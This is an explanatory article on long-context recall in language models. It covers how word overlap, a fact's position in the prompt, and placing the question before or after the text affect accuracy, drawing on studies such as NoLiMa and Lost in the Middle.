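The softmax can explain why shared words matter more in longer inputs. Suppose a token in the needle scores 14 if the question repeats it exactly and 10 if the question is only related to it, while every other token scores 0. These scores are invented, but the arithmetic is the same as in a real model. Among 1,000 tokens, the exact match gets 99.9% of the attention and the related one gets 96%, a difference that hardly matters. Among 32,000 tokens, the exact match still gets 97%, but the related one gets 41%.

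When the text is short, a model can seem equally good at answering questions that share words with it and questions that don't. The difference may appear only in longer text, so someone who tests a prompt on a two-page sample could easily miss it before using the prompt on a two-hundred-page file.

The same arithmetic explains why an irrelevant sentence can do so much harm. Modarressi and colleagues added a sentence to the haystack that contained the question's key word, such as "Dresden", but had nothing to do with any of the characters. Scores fell further. In the illustration, the word "Dresden" in that sentence would score 14 against the needle's 10. The needle's share would then drop to about 2%, whether the text had 1,000 tokens or 32,000. The added sentence doesn't offer a rival answer, since it names nobody. It only draws attention to the wrong place. (Sentences that do offer rival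 answers are the subject of a later section.)

*UNREAL* (2026) reports a similar effect with whole passages on NoLiMa. The prompt always contained the right passage, and the paper compared adding random passages with adding passages that a search system had retrieved for the question. The retrieved passages lowered the score more, and the gap widened as the number of passages grew. Many applications fill the prompt by searching a collection for whatever looks most like the question. The search may well find the right passage, but it also adds the passages most likely to distract the model from it.

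Word order within the needle also affects recall. "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House" and "The Semper Opera House is next to where Yuki lives" contain the same information, but the models did worse with the version that puts the name last. Modarressi and colleagues attribute this to causal attention. When the name comes first, the tokens for the opera house can attend to it, so the model's representation of "Opera House" already includes information about Yuki. If the model then connects a question about Dresden to the opera house, it can get her name from the same tokens.

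When the opera house comes first, its tokens can't contain anything about Yuki, because her name hasn't appeared yet. Her name can still pick up information about the opera house, but a question about Dresden then has to match that information inside the representation of a person's name, where the signal is weaker. On this account, a fact is easier to reach by association when the answer comes before the words that the question points to.

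The needle's depth in the haystack also had an effect, but for two-step questions the total length of the text mattered more.

### What step-by-step reasoning recovers

If a model misses the needle because the question lacks a word the needle contains, it might supply that word itself. Given the question about Dresden, it could first write that Dresden is home to the Semper Opera, and those words would then match the needle exactly. It can do this without finding the needle, because it learned the connection in training.

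Modarressi and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B to reason step by step before answering. Its scores improved, particularly on two-step questions, but they still fell as the text grew. On the ten hardest pairs, three models trained specifically to reason (OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and a version of Llama) were almost perfect on short texts, but all scored below 50% at 32,000 tokens.

A likely reason is that the links in NoLiMa are easy to follow from the needle to the question but hard to follow in reverse. The Semper Opera House is in only one city, Dresden, but Dresden has many landmarks, and a model that hasn't found the needle has no basis for choosing which to write down. Starting from Saxony is harder still, because the model has to produce the right city before the right building. Each extra step multiplies the number of possible cues, and short reasoning will include only a few of them.

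This also suggests that reasoning should help most when the text could refer to the subject of the question in only a few ways. A contract, for example, has only so many ways to refer to ending an agreement, such as "termination", "cancellation" and "notice", and a model could run through all of them. Reasoning should help much less with a question that could be about almost anything in the file.

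### Heads that match and copy

The best-understood mechanism for exact matching in transformers is the induction head. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Li, Benna and colleagues, 2024) describes its behaviour as "match-then-copy". The head finds an earlier copy of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If the prompt mentioned Thornfield Hollow earlier and the model has just written "Thornfield", an induction head makes "Hollow" more likely to come next.

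A single head can't do this alone, because the key of "Hollow" has to contain the information that "Thornfield" came before it. In one common arrangement, two heads in different layers share the work:

1. While the model processes the original text, a head in an earlier layer lets each token draw on the token just before it. The position of "Hollow" now also holds a record of "Thornfield".
2. When "Thornfield" comes up again, a head in a later layer uses it as a query. The query matches the key at "Hollow", because that key reflects the record of the preceding token.
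3. The later head copies "Hollow" to the current position, which raises its probability as the next token.

In another arrangement, the earlier head finds where "Thornfield" appeared and the later head attends to the position after it. Li and colleagues show that this version is close in form to a well-known model of how people recall lists of words. After recalling one word, people tend to recall its neighbours next, more often those that came after it than those before. The attention of induction heads in GPT-2 followed the same pattern.

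Finding a head that behaves this way doesn't prove that the model depends on it. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) tested this by switching heads off in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*. They gave models with 7 to 9 billion parameters a list of 500 common words in random order, followed by a repeat of one word from the middle of the list. They measured the probability each model assigned to each of the other words coming next, and averaged the results over 5,000 random orders to cancel out natural associations between words.

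In the versions of Mistral, Qwen and Gemma trained to follow instructions, the most probable continuation was the word that had originally followed the repeated one. Switching off the 100 strongest induction heads greatly weakened this preference. The probability of that word fell from 4.3% to 1.4% in Mistral, and from 0.42% (with only one head switched off) to 0.02% in Qwen. Switching off 100 random heads mostly strengthened the preference, so the drop was not just a general effect of losing 100 heads.

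Llama was an exception. It showed hardly any preference for the following word to begin with, so Bajaj and colleagues had little to remove. But they also gave Llama and Qwen a copying task, in which the prompt contained examples of a 14-letter list followed by its repetition, and then a new list for the models to repeat. Removing induction heads hurt both models' performance more than removing random heads. Llama's induction heads apparently matter when the prompt makes clear that the task is to copy.

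The probabilities in the word-list test are low even for intact models. One repeated word in a random list is little evidence that the rest of the list will follow, so a matching word on its own is a weak cue for recall.

Induction heads fit the NoLiMa results in one respect. They match identical tokens, and "Dresden" has no earlier copy in the haystack unless somebody adds a distracting sentence, which puts the only copy in the wrong place. But induction heads can't fully explain how Llama 3.3 70B scored 98.5% on direct questions. An induction head copies what comes after a match, and in Yuki's sentence the name comes before "Semper Opera House". Other heads must be matching the phrase and retrieving the name that the model has already stored with it. Neither Li and colleagues nor Bajaj and colleagues looked at NoLiMa questions, so we can only guess which heads do this.

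### Keywords as cues

Some words in a passage should be better cues than others. "Dormouse" narrows down the possible sources of a text far more than "thought" does. Dinh and colleagues tested whether models depend on distinctive words like "dormouse" by blocking attention to them.

They gave each model 512 tokens from a well-known book, such as *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, and had it continue with the next 40. They used only passages that the model could continue word for word. Then they picked 20 keywords for the book and set the keys of those words to zero so that queries could no longer match them. In most models, they did this in just a few heads. For *Alice*, one set of keywords included "dormouse", "mushroom" and "caterpillar".

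The models reproduced less of the text when Dinh and colleagues blocked the keywords, and in most models the loss was greater than when they blocked the same number of random words. The difference was clearest in Olmo 2, where they blocked the words in every head. Blocking keywords sharply reduced its recall, while blocking random words had very little effect.

The evidence that distinctive words are special is weaker than it looks, because the comparison was with random words from a novel, which include many like "the" and "of". Other content words would have been a fairer comparison. Dinh and colleagues also tried keywords chosen by a different method, which for *Alice* were largely common words such as "had", "thought" and "time". Blocking those reduced recall even more, although it also damaged the models' writing in general.

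Since the models had memorised these books in training, the NoLiMa comparison is much stronger evidence about recall from the prompt itself.

### A test in which exact copies failed

One small experiment seems to contradict all of this. *Memory GAPS* (Chauvet, 2024) gave Mistral 7B a memory test that Tulving designed for people. The model received a list of 48 common words and then 32 cues. Eight cues were copies of words on the list, eight were strongly associated with a word on it, eight rhymed with one, and eight were unrelated.

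In the recognition task, the model had to decide whether the cue was on the list. In the recall task, it had to name a word on the list that it associated with the cue. In the immediate version, every prompt contained the list and the cue. In the delayed version, the list came at the start of a chat and the cues followed in later messages.

| Cue | Judged to be on the list, immediate | Judged to be on the list, delayed | Recall, immediate | Recall, delayed | Recall by people, delayed |
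|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of a listed word | 100% | 46% | 46% | 0% | 60% |
| Associated word | 0% | 47% | 49% | 40% | 37% |
| Rhyme | 0% | 50% | 18% | 1% | 31% |
| Unrelated word | 0% | 41% | 8% | 0% | 2% |

In the delayed test, associated words produced 40% recall, while an exact copy, which should be the best cue, produced none. Chauvet suggests that associations from training outweighed the model's memory of the list.

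A more basic problem is that Mistral may not have had the list in its input during the delayed tests. In the recognition test, it judged 46% of the copied words to be on the list, along with 41% to 50% of the words that were not, so it did no better than chance. It had made no mistakes when the list was in the same prompt. When Chauvet asked for words by their position in the delayed test, the answers came from a different list, and in one run they were all fruits. These results can't rule out that the chat software failed to resend the original list.

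A model could also reach the 40% for associated words without seeing the list. Chauvet collected those cues partly by asking a language model which word went with each word on the list, and partly from synonyms and antonyms, so a model given "hot" may well answer "cold" even if it never read the list.

In the immediate test, copies and associated words did about equally well as recall cues (46% and 49%). But Mistral was asked to name a word that the cue evoked, and the cue itself is an odd answer to that. Many of its failures with copied cues may therefore come from how it understood the task. When it was asked only whether the word was on the list, exact matching worked perfectly. Results from a single small model from 2023 are also weak evidence against the much larger NoLiMa comparison.

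### Newer models

Models have improved since the first NoLiMa results, but word overlap still affects the models tested so far. An appendix to *NoLiMa* covers GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4, all from 2025, which also lost accuracy as the text grew.

Small open models still do badly. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) gives scores for two of them, both on NoLiMa and on a more ordinary question-answering test called QA-1:

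| Model | Test | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | NoLiMa | 36.7% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | QA-1 | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | NoLiMa | 30.6% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | QA-1 | 85.2% | 75.4% |

QA-1 alone overstates how well both models handle 32,000 tokens. Their low NoLiMa scores at 4,000 tokens suggest that they also lack some of the knowledge or reasoning that the questions need. But access to the relevant text is part of the problem too. The paper's method, which adjusts how the model represents positions in the text according to the question, raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 36.7% to 56.5% at 4,000 tokens and from 17.2% to 29.1% at 32,000.

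Developers can also train models to depend less on shared words. *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026) does this with needles that share no keywords with the question, made by replacing terms with others from a database of "is a" relations. The paper states that current models still rely heavily on word matching, but it cites earlier studies for this, including NoLiMa, rather than measuring it. If such training becomes common, a good NoLiMa score will be harder to interpret, because a model may have been trained for that kind of test without getting much better at loose matches in general.

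The evidence is more indirect for the strongest recent models. Banerjee and colleagues extended NoLiMa to texts of a million characters, or roughly 200,000 tokens, and tested 13 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They required each model to give the numbers of the lines that supported its answer. This turned out to help the models reason, which fits Anthropic's advice to have Claude quote the relevant parts of a document first. The required format puts the line numbers before the answer, so the model has to choose a place in the text before it gives a name.

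Checking the line numbers also revealed failures that the answers alone would have hidden. When two sentences in the text were relevant, models often cited only part of the evidence. When the text contradicted what a model had learned in training, the model more often answered correctly without citing the right lines. So a correct answer to an indirect question doesn't guarantee that the model found the passage.

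*Beyond the Needle's Illusion* (2026) concludes that the main obstacle in very large collections is distinguishing the right passage from others with a similar meaning, rather than handling the length.

*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (Jain and Velingker, 2026) describes a harder test of whether models can answer without matching words. Models were given lists of random letter strings about 128,000 tokens long and asked to find a run of neighbouring strings with a certain property. In the easier task, the strings had to contain particular letters, which the model could match to the question. In the harder task, the run had to be in alphabetical order, which the model can check only by comparing neighbouring strings.

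GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did quite well on several of the basic tasks, but alphabetical order was harder for them than matching letters. Accuracy dropped steeply when Jain and Velingker added runs that were almost in order. Some of this difficulty comes from computation rather than recall, since checking every pair in such a list takes a lot of work and the models could write at most 16,000 tokens.

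Jain and Velingker also varied the question about matching letters without changing the answer, since the list always contained exactly one run that fitted. Most models did much worse when asked for all such runs than when asked for any one of them, although Opus 4.6 did much better. Asking for all of them requires a model to rule out the rest of the list, so a question can make the same passage harder to retrieve even if it contains the right words.

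## Does it matter where in the prompt the fact stands?

It can matter, but much less predictably than in 2023. That year, moving the passage with the answer from first to tenth place among 20 documents cut the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo from 75.8% to 53.8%. Two years later, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash made no mistakes on simple questions about facts spread through almost a million tokens. In many smaller models, position alone still changes recall. Some do best with text at the start or end of the prompt, and others only with text near the end.

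### The U-shaped curve

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, ran the experiment that gave the effect its name. They took 2,655 questions from Google searches, each with a Wikipedia paragraph that answers it. To each they added distractors, passages that a search system rated as highly relevant to the question but that didn't contain the answer. They then moved the answer passage to different places among the distractors and counted a response as right if it contained an accepted answer. These are the scores with 20 passages, or about 3,000 tokens:

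| Model | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | No passages | Answer passage alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% | 56.1% | 88.3% |
| LongChat 13B | 68.6% | 57.4% | 55.3% | 52.5% | 55.0% | 35.0% | 83.4% |
| Claude 1.3 | 59.9% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% | 48.3% | 76.1% |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7% | 51.8% | 52.2% | 52.7% | 56.3% | 31.5% | 81.9% |

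GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores form a U when plotted against the fact's position in the prompt. People who recall a list of words show a similar pattern, which psychologists call the serial-position effect. But the depth of the U already varied a lot between models. Claude 1.3 lost only about 4 points when the fact was in the middle, and LongChat gained little when it was at the end.

With the right passage in the middle, GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse than with no passages (53.8% against 56.1%). The comparison is a little unfair because the prompt limited the model to the search results, so it wasn't supposed to fall back on trained knowledge if it missed the right passage.

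Liu and colleagues also ruled out some simpler explanations. The effect remained when they replaced the distractors with random Wikipedia passages, and when they shuffled the distractors and told the model the order was random. It even appeared in an exact-matching task, where the model had to find a random code in a list and return the code paired with it. With 300 pairs, the longer-context version of GPT-3.5 Turbo fell to 45.6% accuracy at its worst position, while Claude 1.3 was nearly perfect at every position.

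### What newer models do

In *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* (2025), McKinnon, who works at Google, looked for the same effect in Gemini 2.5 Flash. McKinnon inserted 20 invented exchanges at even intervals into the script of the sitcom *Friends*, including one in which Monica tells Phoebe that her favourite ice cream flavour is honey lavender. McKinnon then asked 26 questions about these exchanges in a single prompt, with the model's reasoning turned off. The test was repeated at seven lengths, up to 92% of the model's 1,048,576-token limit, and the model answered all 26 questions correctly every time.

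This test is small, with one prompt per length, but it would almost certainly have revealed a dip as deep as GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Like most needle tests, it also uses easy questions that share words with the text. The same model lost accuracy on longer NoLiMa texts, so a model can show no position effects on easy questions and still have trouble with long text.

Open models show a more complicated pattern. *HELMET* (2024), a set of tests with up to 128,000 tokens, found that models mostly favoured the end of the text, and that in long inputs they often did better with a fact in the middle than at the start. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, tried to reconcile this with the U-shaped curve by measuring length as a share of each model's context window. They tested six models with windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, filled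 between 6% and 100% of each window, and put the relevant text first, in the middle or last. They defined two measures:

$$\text{start advantage} = A_{\text{first}} - A_{\text{middle}}, \qquad \text{end advantage} = A_{\text{last}} - A_{\text{middle}}$$

Here $A$ is accuracy at each position, and a U-shaped curve requires both measures to be positive. Both were clearly positive for inputs up to about half the context window. In longer inputs, the start advantage shrank and became negative for simple recall, while the end advantage persisted. When the input filled the window, Llama 3 70B did best on reasoning questions if the relevant text came last and worst if it came first.

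The half-window rule doesn't fit every model. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, 20 passages filled about 72% of the window in GPT-3.5 Turbo's standard version but only 18% in its longer version. The two versions scored within 0.3 points of each other at every position, and both had a large advantage for facts at the start. The rule may therefore reflect how much long text a model saw in training rather than its window size. Veseli and colleagues similarly suggest that the U appears in short inputs because models train mostly on short texts.

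They also separated finding a fact from reasoning with it. For each test text, they asked a recall question that one sentence answered directly and a reasoning question that depended on the same sentence. When a model got the recall question wrong, it got the reasoning question right only 35% to 52% of the time, about what guessing would achieve on true-or-false questions. When it got the recall question right, its reasoning accuracy was 72% to 82% and depended much less on position. Position therefore seems to affect mainly whether the model finds the text.

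Mid-sized open models still showed position effects in 2026. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) tested Gemma3-12B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-14B on inputs of 32,000 tokens. All three benefited little from evidence in the early and middle parts of the text, and most from evidence in the final tenth. The two Qwen models used the evidence almost perfectly when they received it in compact form, so the difficulty came from the long text around it.

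Position may matter less in everyday search applications. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites earlier work in which it made only a marginal difference there, because it affected distracting passages as well as the right one.

There is little direct evidence about how the strongest current models do on hard recall tasks. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) measured something related: how far one piece of evidence changed a model's stated belief when it came first, fourth, seventh or tenth among neutral items. Putting the evidence first made no detectable difference for GPT-5.6-sol. Claude Opus 5 gave the evidence less weight when it came first, and Qwen3 gave it more. The test concerns weighing evidence rather than recalling it, but it is another reason not to assume that position affects all models in the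 same way.

### Moving only the answer

A language model doesn't have to use attention. A state-space model reads text in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size. If attention causes the U-shaped curve, these models should have a different one. Behera, Solanki and Anand (2026), in *Mixing Matters*, tested this with 800 of Liu and colleagues' questions. For each question they wrote ten prompts with the same nine distractors in the same order, and moved only the answer passage. Their main comparison used three models of similar size with the same training text:

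| Model | Type | Start advantage | End advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | Transformer | +5.2 points | +7.5 points |
| Mamba 2.8B | State-space | −0.1 points | +7.7 points |
| Mamba-2 2.7B | State-space | −1.8 points | +10.5 points |

All three models recalled facts better from the end of the prompt, but only the transformer also recalled them better from the start. The three models also differ in other ways, such as their number of layers. A closer comparison used two models with 8 billion parameters that differed only in that one had some attention layers. The advantage for facts at the start was 1.9 points larger in the model with attention, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

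The wording and layout of the prompt mattered about as much as the type of model. Changing the template cut a transformer's start advantage from 7.0 points to 0.5. Moving or repeating the question also changed the position curve (see the next section), so each curve describes a model with a particular prompt.

The models were small, and the main three are several years old. Three more recent ones, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, had start advantages of 4.1 to 7.6 points. Behera and colleagues call their results exploratory and have set aside another 1,855 questions for a confirmatory test they have not yet run.

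### Why the ends have an advantage

Part of the U-shaped curve may come from the transformer's design. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) shows that a transformer has a similar curve before any training. At that stage its queries and keys are random, so no token matches any other especially well, and each token takes an average of itself and all the tokens before it.

A text of three tokens is enough to see what follows. With one attention layer, the last token draws equally on all three. With two layers, the first token gains an advantage, because the second token has already mixed in some of the first by the time the last token draws on it. In a real transformer, each layer also adds its result to what the token already contained, through what engineers call a residual connection. This preserves much of the last token's own content. If each layer keeps half of the old content,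 the result is a small U:

| Illustration: what the last token contains | First token | Middle token | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one layer | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After two layers | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| After two layers that each keep half of the old content | 32% | 24% | 44% |

For a long text and $H$ layers without residual connections, Chowdhury derives the influence of a token at relative position $x$, where 0 is the start and 1 is the end:

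$$\rho_H(x)=\frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}$$

With two layers, this is $\ln(1/x)$, which is about 4.6 at 1% of the way into the text, 0.7 in the middle and 0 at the end. Residual connections then add a peak at the final token. In an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model, the measured influence of each position followed the predicted order almost exactly (rank correlation 0.99). Ordinary training kept the overall U shape but added sharp peaks at the boundaries between documents.

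Chowdhury doesn't claim that influence is the same as recall. The theory also explains the start of the curve better than the end. In the untrained model, the final peak covers only one token. In Liu and colleagues' prompts, that token comes after the question, so the peak can't directly explain why models recall the last passage better than the middle ones. Chowdhury suggests that training spreads the peak to earlier tokens.

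Training could also create the curve by rewarding different kinds of recall. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in another paper called *Lost in the Middle*, trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a small Llama model from scratch on lists of 64 items. Models trained to repeat a whole list in any order were nearly perfect and usually began with the first items, while those trained to repeat only the last few items favoured the end. When trained on both tasks together, the GPT-2 models developed a U-shaped curve. Llama still recalled almost everything, but it began its answers from either end of the list.

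The experiment shows that a mixture of demands can produce the curve, but not that ordinary training text contains such a mixture. It seems plausible that it does, because the next word usually depends on the last few sentences and occasionally on something much earlier.

Salvatore and colleagues also studied attention sinks, which are tokens at the start of a text that receive a large share of attention regardless of their content. When they disrupted the layers with the strongest sinks, the recall advantage for items at the start disappeared, and so did the U-shaped recall curve in the GPT-2 models. Recall of the last few items hardly changed. But in GPT-2 the disruption also lowered recall across the whole list, so the sinks seem to affect more than recall of the first items.

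Other comparisons point to causal attention as a cause. In T5, an older kind of transformer, tokens in the input can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, and the version that Salvatore and colleagues trained showed no preference for the start. Liu and colleagues found that the accuracy of a similar model, Flan-UL2, varied by only 1.9 points between its best and worst positions on texts no longer than those it was trained on. On longer texts, its accuracy also followed a U-shaped curve, which causal attention can't explain.

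However, a start advantage doesn't require attention. Salvatore and colleagues found a strong one in a recurrent network, which keeps a running summary as state-space models do. This makes it harder to explain why Behera and colleagues' state-space models had none.

### Position effects without meaning

In ordinary text, the effect of position is hard to separate from that of content, because introductions and conclusions often contain the important points. *Beyond Semantics* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using random tokens. Each prompt contained five three-token "episodes", with 200 random tokens between one and the next. The middle token was the same in all five. If the episodes were BAH, CAF, XAM, GAD and RAP, with each letter standing for a token, the model should predict "M" after a prompt ending in "XA".

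The four transformers tested usually gave the right token the highest probability, wherever its episode appeared in the prompt. In Llama, Mistral and Qwen, that probability was generally higher for later episodes. The paper's abstract reports that recall was weakest for episodes in the middle, but its detailed results mostly describe an advantage for episodes at the end.

A simpler experiment repeated one token throughout a random text and measured the probability each model gave to the tokens that had followed it earlier. Mistral gave higher probability to tokens that had followed later repetitions, and the state-space model Falcon-Mamba to those that had followed earlier ones. For Gemma, the probability was higher for tokens from the middle when there were few repetitions and from the end when there were many. This kind of recall depends partly on induction heads, described in the previous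 section.

Bajaj and colleagues averaged over hundreds or thousands of random texts, so the content of any one text can't explain these position effects. The effects evidently come from the models themselves, but they differ even between models of similar size and design.

### Training a model to ignore position

If training can teach a model to favour certain positions, it should also be able to teach the model to ignore them. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Make Position Uninformative*, published a method for this in November 2026:

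1. Put the answer document in a random place among 20 and shuffle the distractors.
2. Record the model's answer when it reads the answer document alone.
3. Train a small addition to the model's weights so that it gives the same answer when it reads all 20.

For Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023, this took 2,287 examples and 51 minutes on one graphics processor. These are its scores on 735 questions that Ma and colleagues kept back until the method was final:

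| Position of the answer document | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.0% | 49.1% | 46.7% | 48.2% | 58.0% |
| After training | 55.1% | 57.0% | 61.1% | 64.5% | 65.7% |

Accuracy at the worst position rose from 46.7% to 55.1%. This is the most useful figure for someone who can't control where the answer will be. The dip in the middle is gone, but accuracy now rises steadily as the answer moves towards the end of the prompt. The small loss at the first position could be due to chance, though on the development questions it was 4.4 points and statistically significant.

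Ma and colleagues trace the remaining slope to Vicuna's rotary position encoding, a common method that rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. This tends to weaken matches over long distances. When they reduced the rotation, the trained model's curve became flatter but the original model's U-shaped curve became deeper, so adjusting the encoding alone would not have solved the problem.

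The method also worked on newer and larger models. Across six models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, it raised the average score and the score at the worst position in all 12 comparisons. Qwen2.5-7B improved at every position. Vicuna also got better at looking up random codes, which was not part of the training. Its general knowledge scores barely changed.

Shuffling the documents may matter more than using the model's own answers. Vicuna did about as well when Ma and colleagues trained it on the same shuffled documents with ordinary correct answers instead of its own. When they left the distractors in the order a search system returns them, with the most misleading ones first, the model learned to favour the end. Reversing that order shifted its preference back towards the start.

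Giving less weight to early documents helps a model do well on such training data. Suppose half of all answer documents look very convincing, as do a quarter of early distractors but only a twentieth of late ones. A convincing look then multiplies the odds that a document holds the answer by 2 if it comes early and by 10 if it comes late. Only the arrangement of the training prompts changed, so this result is the clearest evidence that training data can cause position effects. Developers who train a model on ordinary search results may therefore create such an effect by accident.

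*Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) trained Mistral 7B on questions about short passages hidden in texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, on the theory that long-text training had not taught models that important information can appear anywhere. *LongCrafter* (2026) reported almost perfect retrieval at every position tested, from the 1st to the 20th. Models trained on two competing datasets got worse as the right document moved later, falling to about 71% and 40%. McKinnon suggests that changes in training could also explain Gemini's similar scores across positions, but did not test this.

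### When the position is the cue

Users sometimes ask for an item by its position, such as the second-to-last entry in a log. Models can be surprisingly bad at this. In *The Position Curse*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 the letters X, V, Z and Y and asked for the second-to-last one. With reasoning turned off, the model was wrong 27% of the time.

They then tested a range of models on lists of 5, 10 and 20 items, with three solved examples in each prompt to make the task clear. Counting from the end was consistently harder than counting from the start. With 20 items, Qwen3.5-9B found the right item 83.9% of the time when counting from the start and 16.1% when counting from the end. The model could report the length of such lists almost perfectly, so a general inability to count doesn't explain the difference.

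Causal attention is a likely explanation. As a model reads a list, it can count the items and store each one's position from the start. It can't store the position from the end, because the rest of the list hasn't appeared yet. To find the second-to-last item, it has to work out the list's length, subtract one, and look up the item at that position. Zhang and colleagues also think the subtraction is the difficult part, but they call their account speculation.

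Reasoning lets a model write out this calculation. It raised the average score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 63% to 94% across four kinds of position question, but didn't help the two smallest models. Extra training on position questions raised Qwen3.5-4B's score on a test of picking items from lists in Python code from 32.2% to 70.8%.

A request for "the second-to-last clause" gives the model none of the clause's own words to match, so it has to work out which clause is meant from its position. A request for "the clause about late payment" lets the model search by content, which it does much better.

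## Does it matter whether the question comes before or after the text?

The order usually matters, and most models do better when the question comes after the text. In 21 open models with up to 9 billion parameters, average accuracy on reading-comprehension questions was 69.3% when the passage came first and 54.5% when it came last. When the question comes first, causal attention lets a model use it while processing the passage, but models make little use of this unless the question contains an exact string to look for. People, by contrast, generally find an answer more easily if they know the question before they start reading.

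### What each order makes possible

Suppose a rental contract requires the tenant to give 60 days' notice, and the question is how long the notice period is. Under causal attention, the order determines which part the model can process in the light of the other:

| Stage | Contract first | Question first |
|---|---|---|
| Processing the contract | The model can't use the question | The model can compare each clause with the question |
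| Processing the question | The model can search the contract | The model can't use the contract |
| Starting the answer | The model can use both | The model can use both |

If the contract comes first, the model processes "60 days" before it sees the question about notice. This does little harm, because the question's tokens can still attend to every clause, and can do so in several steps across the model's many layers. For example, an early layer might find the clause about notice, and a later one might pick out the number.

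If the question comes first, the model could in principle mark "60 days" as the likely answer while processing the clause. But the question's tokens contain no information about the contract, and the model can't update them after reading it. If the model hasn't marked the clause, it has to connect the question to the clause entirely at the first token of the answer.

One small experiment suggests that models don't mark text in this way very much. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) measured how easily a word's last letter could be read from the internal representations of 16 models. In all 16, this was easier when a question about the last letter came before the word. But the comparison sentence also began differently, so a follow-up added a version that started with "In the word" and put the question afterwards. Changing "The" to "In" altered the word's representation as much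 as the question did. The original result is therefore poor evidence that the models encoded the word to suit the question, although results for single words may not apply to whole clauses.

### Why long documents should come first

For years, Anthropic has recommended putting the text before the question. In an earlier version of its guidance, it advised developers to place documents of about 20,000 tokens or more near the top of the prompt, above the question, instructions and examples. It reported that putting the question at the end could improve responses by up to 30%, especially with several complex documents. Willison (2024) quoted this figure in *Long context prompting tips*. Anthropic's current guide gives the same advice for its latest models but no longer includes the number. Neither version describes the tests, and "up to 30%" is a best case rather than an average.

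Ok and Lee (2026) provide much more detailed evidence in *Lost in the Prompt Order*. They gave models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families four sets of multiple-choice questions about short passages, placing the passage either before or after the question and its options. They took the option letter with the highest probability as the model's answer, so the models could not reason first. When the passage came last, the models did about as well as with no passage.

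Ok and Lee checked two simpler explanations and found evidence against both. The first was that models rarely see this layout in training. But five solved examples in the same layout raised accuracy by only 3.1 points, and the difference between the two orders was nearly the same in models with and without instruction training. The second was that the models forgot the options while processing the passage, but they could repeat an option exactly 94.7% of the time, compared with 93.5% in the better order.

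The remaining explanation is that the options' tokens can't draw on a passage that comes after them. Ok and Lee tested this by changing what the options could draw on:

| Prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Passage, question, options | 69.3% |
| The same, but with attention from the options to the passage blocked | 42.5% |
| Question, options, passage | 54.5% |
| The same, but with the options' representations copied from the better order | 60.5% |
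| Question, options, passage, options again | 62.8% |

The blocking experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. Accuracy fell well below the 54.5% scored with the prompt in which the options also can't draw on the passage, so blocking attention must have disrupted the models in other ways. The last two rows are more convincing, because repeating the options recovered more than half of the lost accuracy. The repetition added no new information, but it let the models use the passage when they processed the options again.

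A comparison with other designs also supports the explanation. The order made almost no difference for Dream, a 7-billion-parameter model whose tokens can attend in both directions within a block of text.

When the passage comes last, causal attention lets its tokens draw on the question and the options, so a model could compare each sentence with them as it processes the passage. Ok and Lee therefore overstate their case when they argue that the model must make the whole comparison at the final step. The low scores show only that these models do little of this earlier comparison.

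That resolves the apparent conflict between Anthropic's advice to put the question last and the advantage of knowing the question in advance. A model that gets the question first could use it while processing the text, but mostly doesn't. It also can't use the question's tokens to search the text, which models normally do well.

The effect extends beyond multiple choice. Ok and Lee also had ten models write free answers to questions, with the right passage followed by four similar ones that didn't contain the answer. Putting the passages before the question raised the score by 15.1 points on a scale from 0 to 100 that gives partial credit for overlapping words.

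The role of passage length is less clear. The difference between the orders was 21 to 25 points for the two sets with longer passages, but only 6 to 7 points for the two with shorter ones. Ok and Lee attribute this to length, but the sets differ in other ways. One of the short sets consists of science questions, and the models got 86.9% of those right even in the worse order, probably because they had learned much of the science in training and gained little from the passage.

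The order also affects newer and larger models. With its reasoning off, Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 87.4% when the passage came first and 75.5% when it came last. Asking it to reason step by step reduced the difference from 11.8 points to 2.0. The same request cut the average difference in the open models only by about half, from 14.7 points to 7.5. Reasoning helps because the tokens the model writes come after everything else, so they can draw on both the passage and the options.

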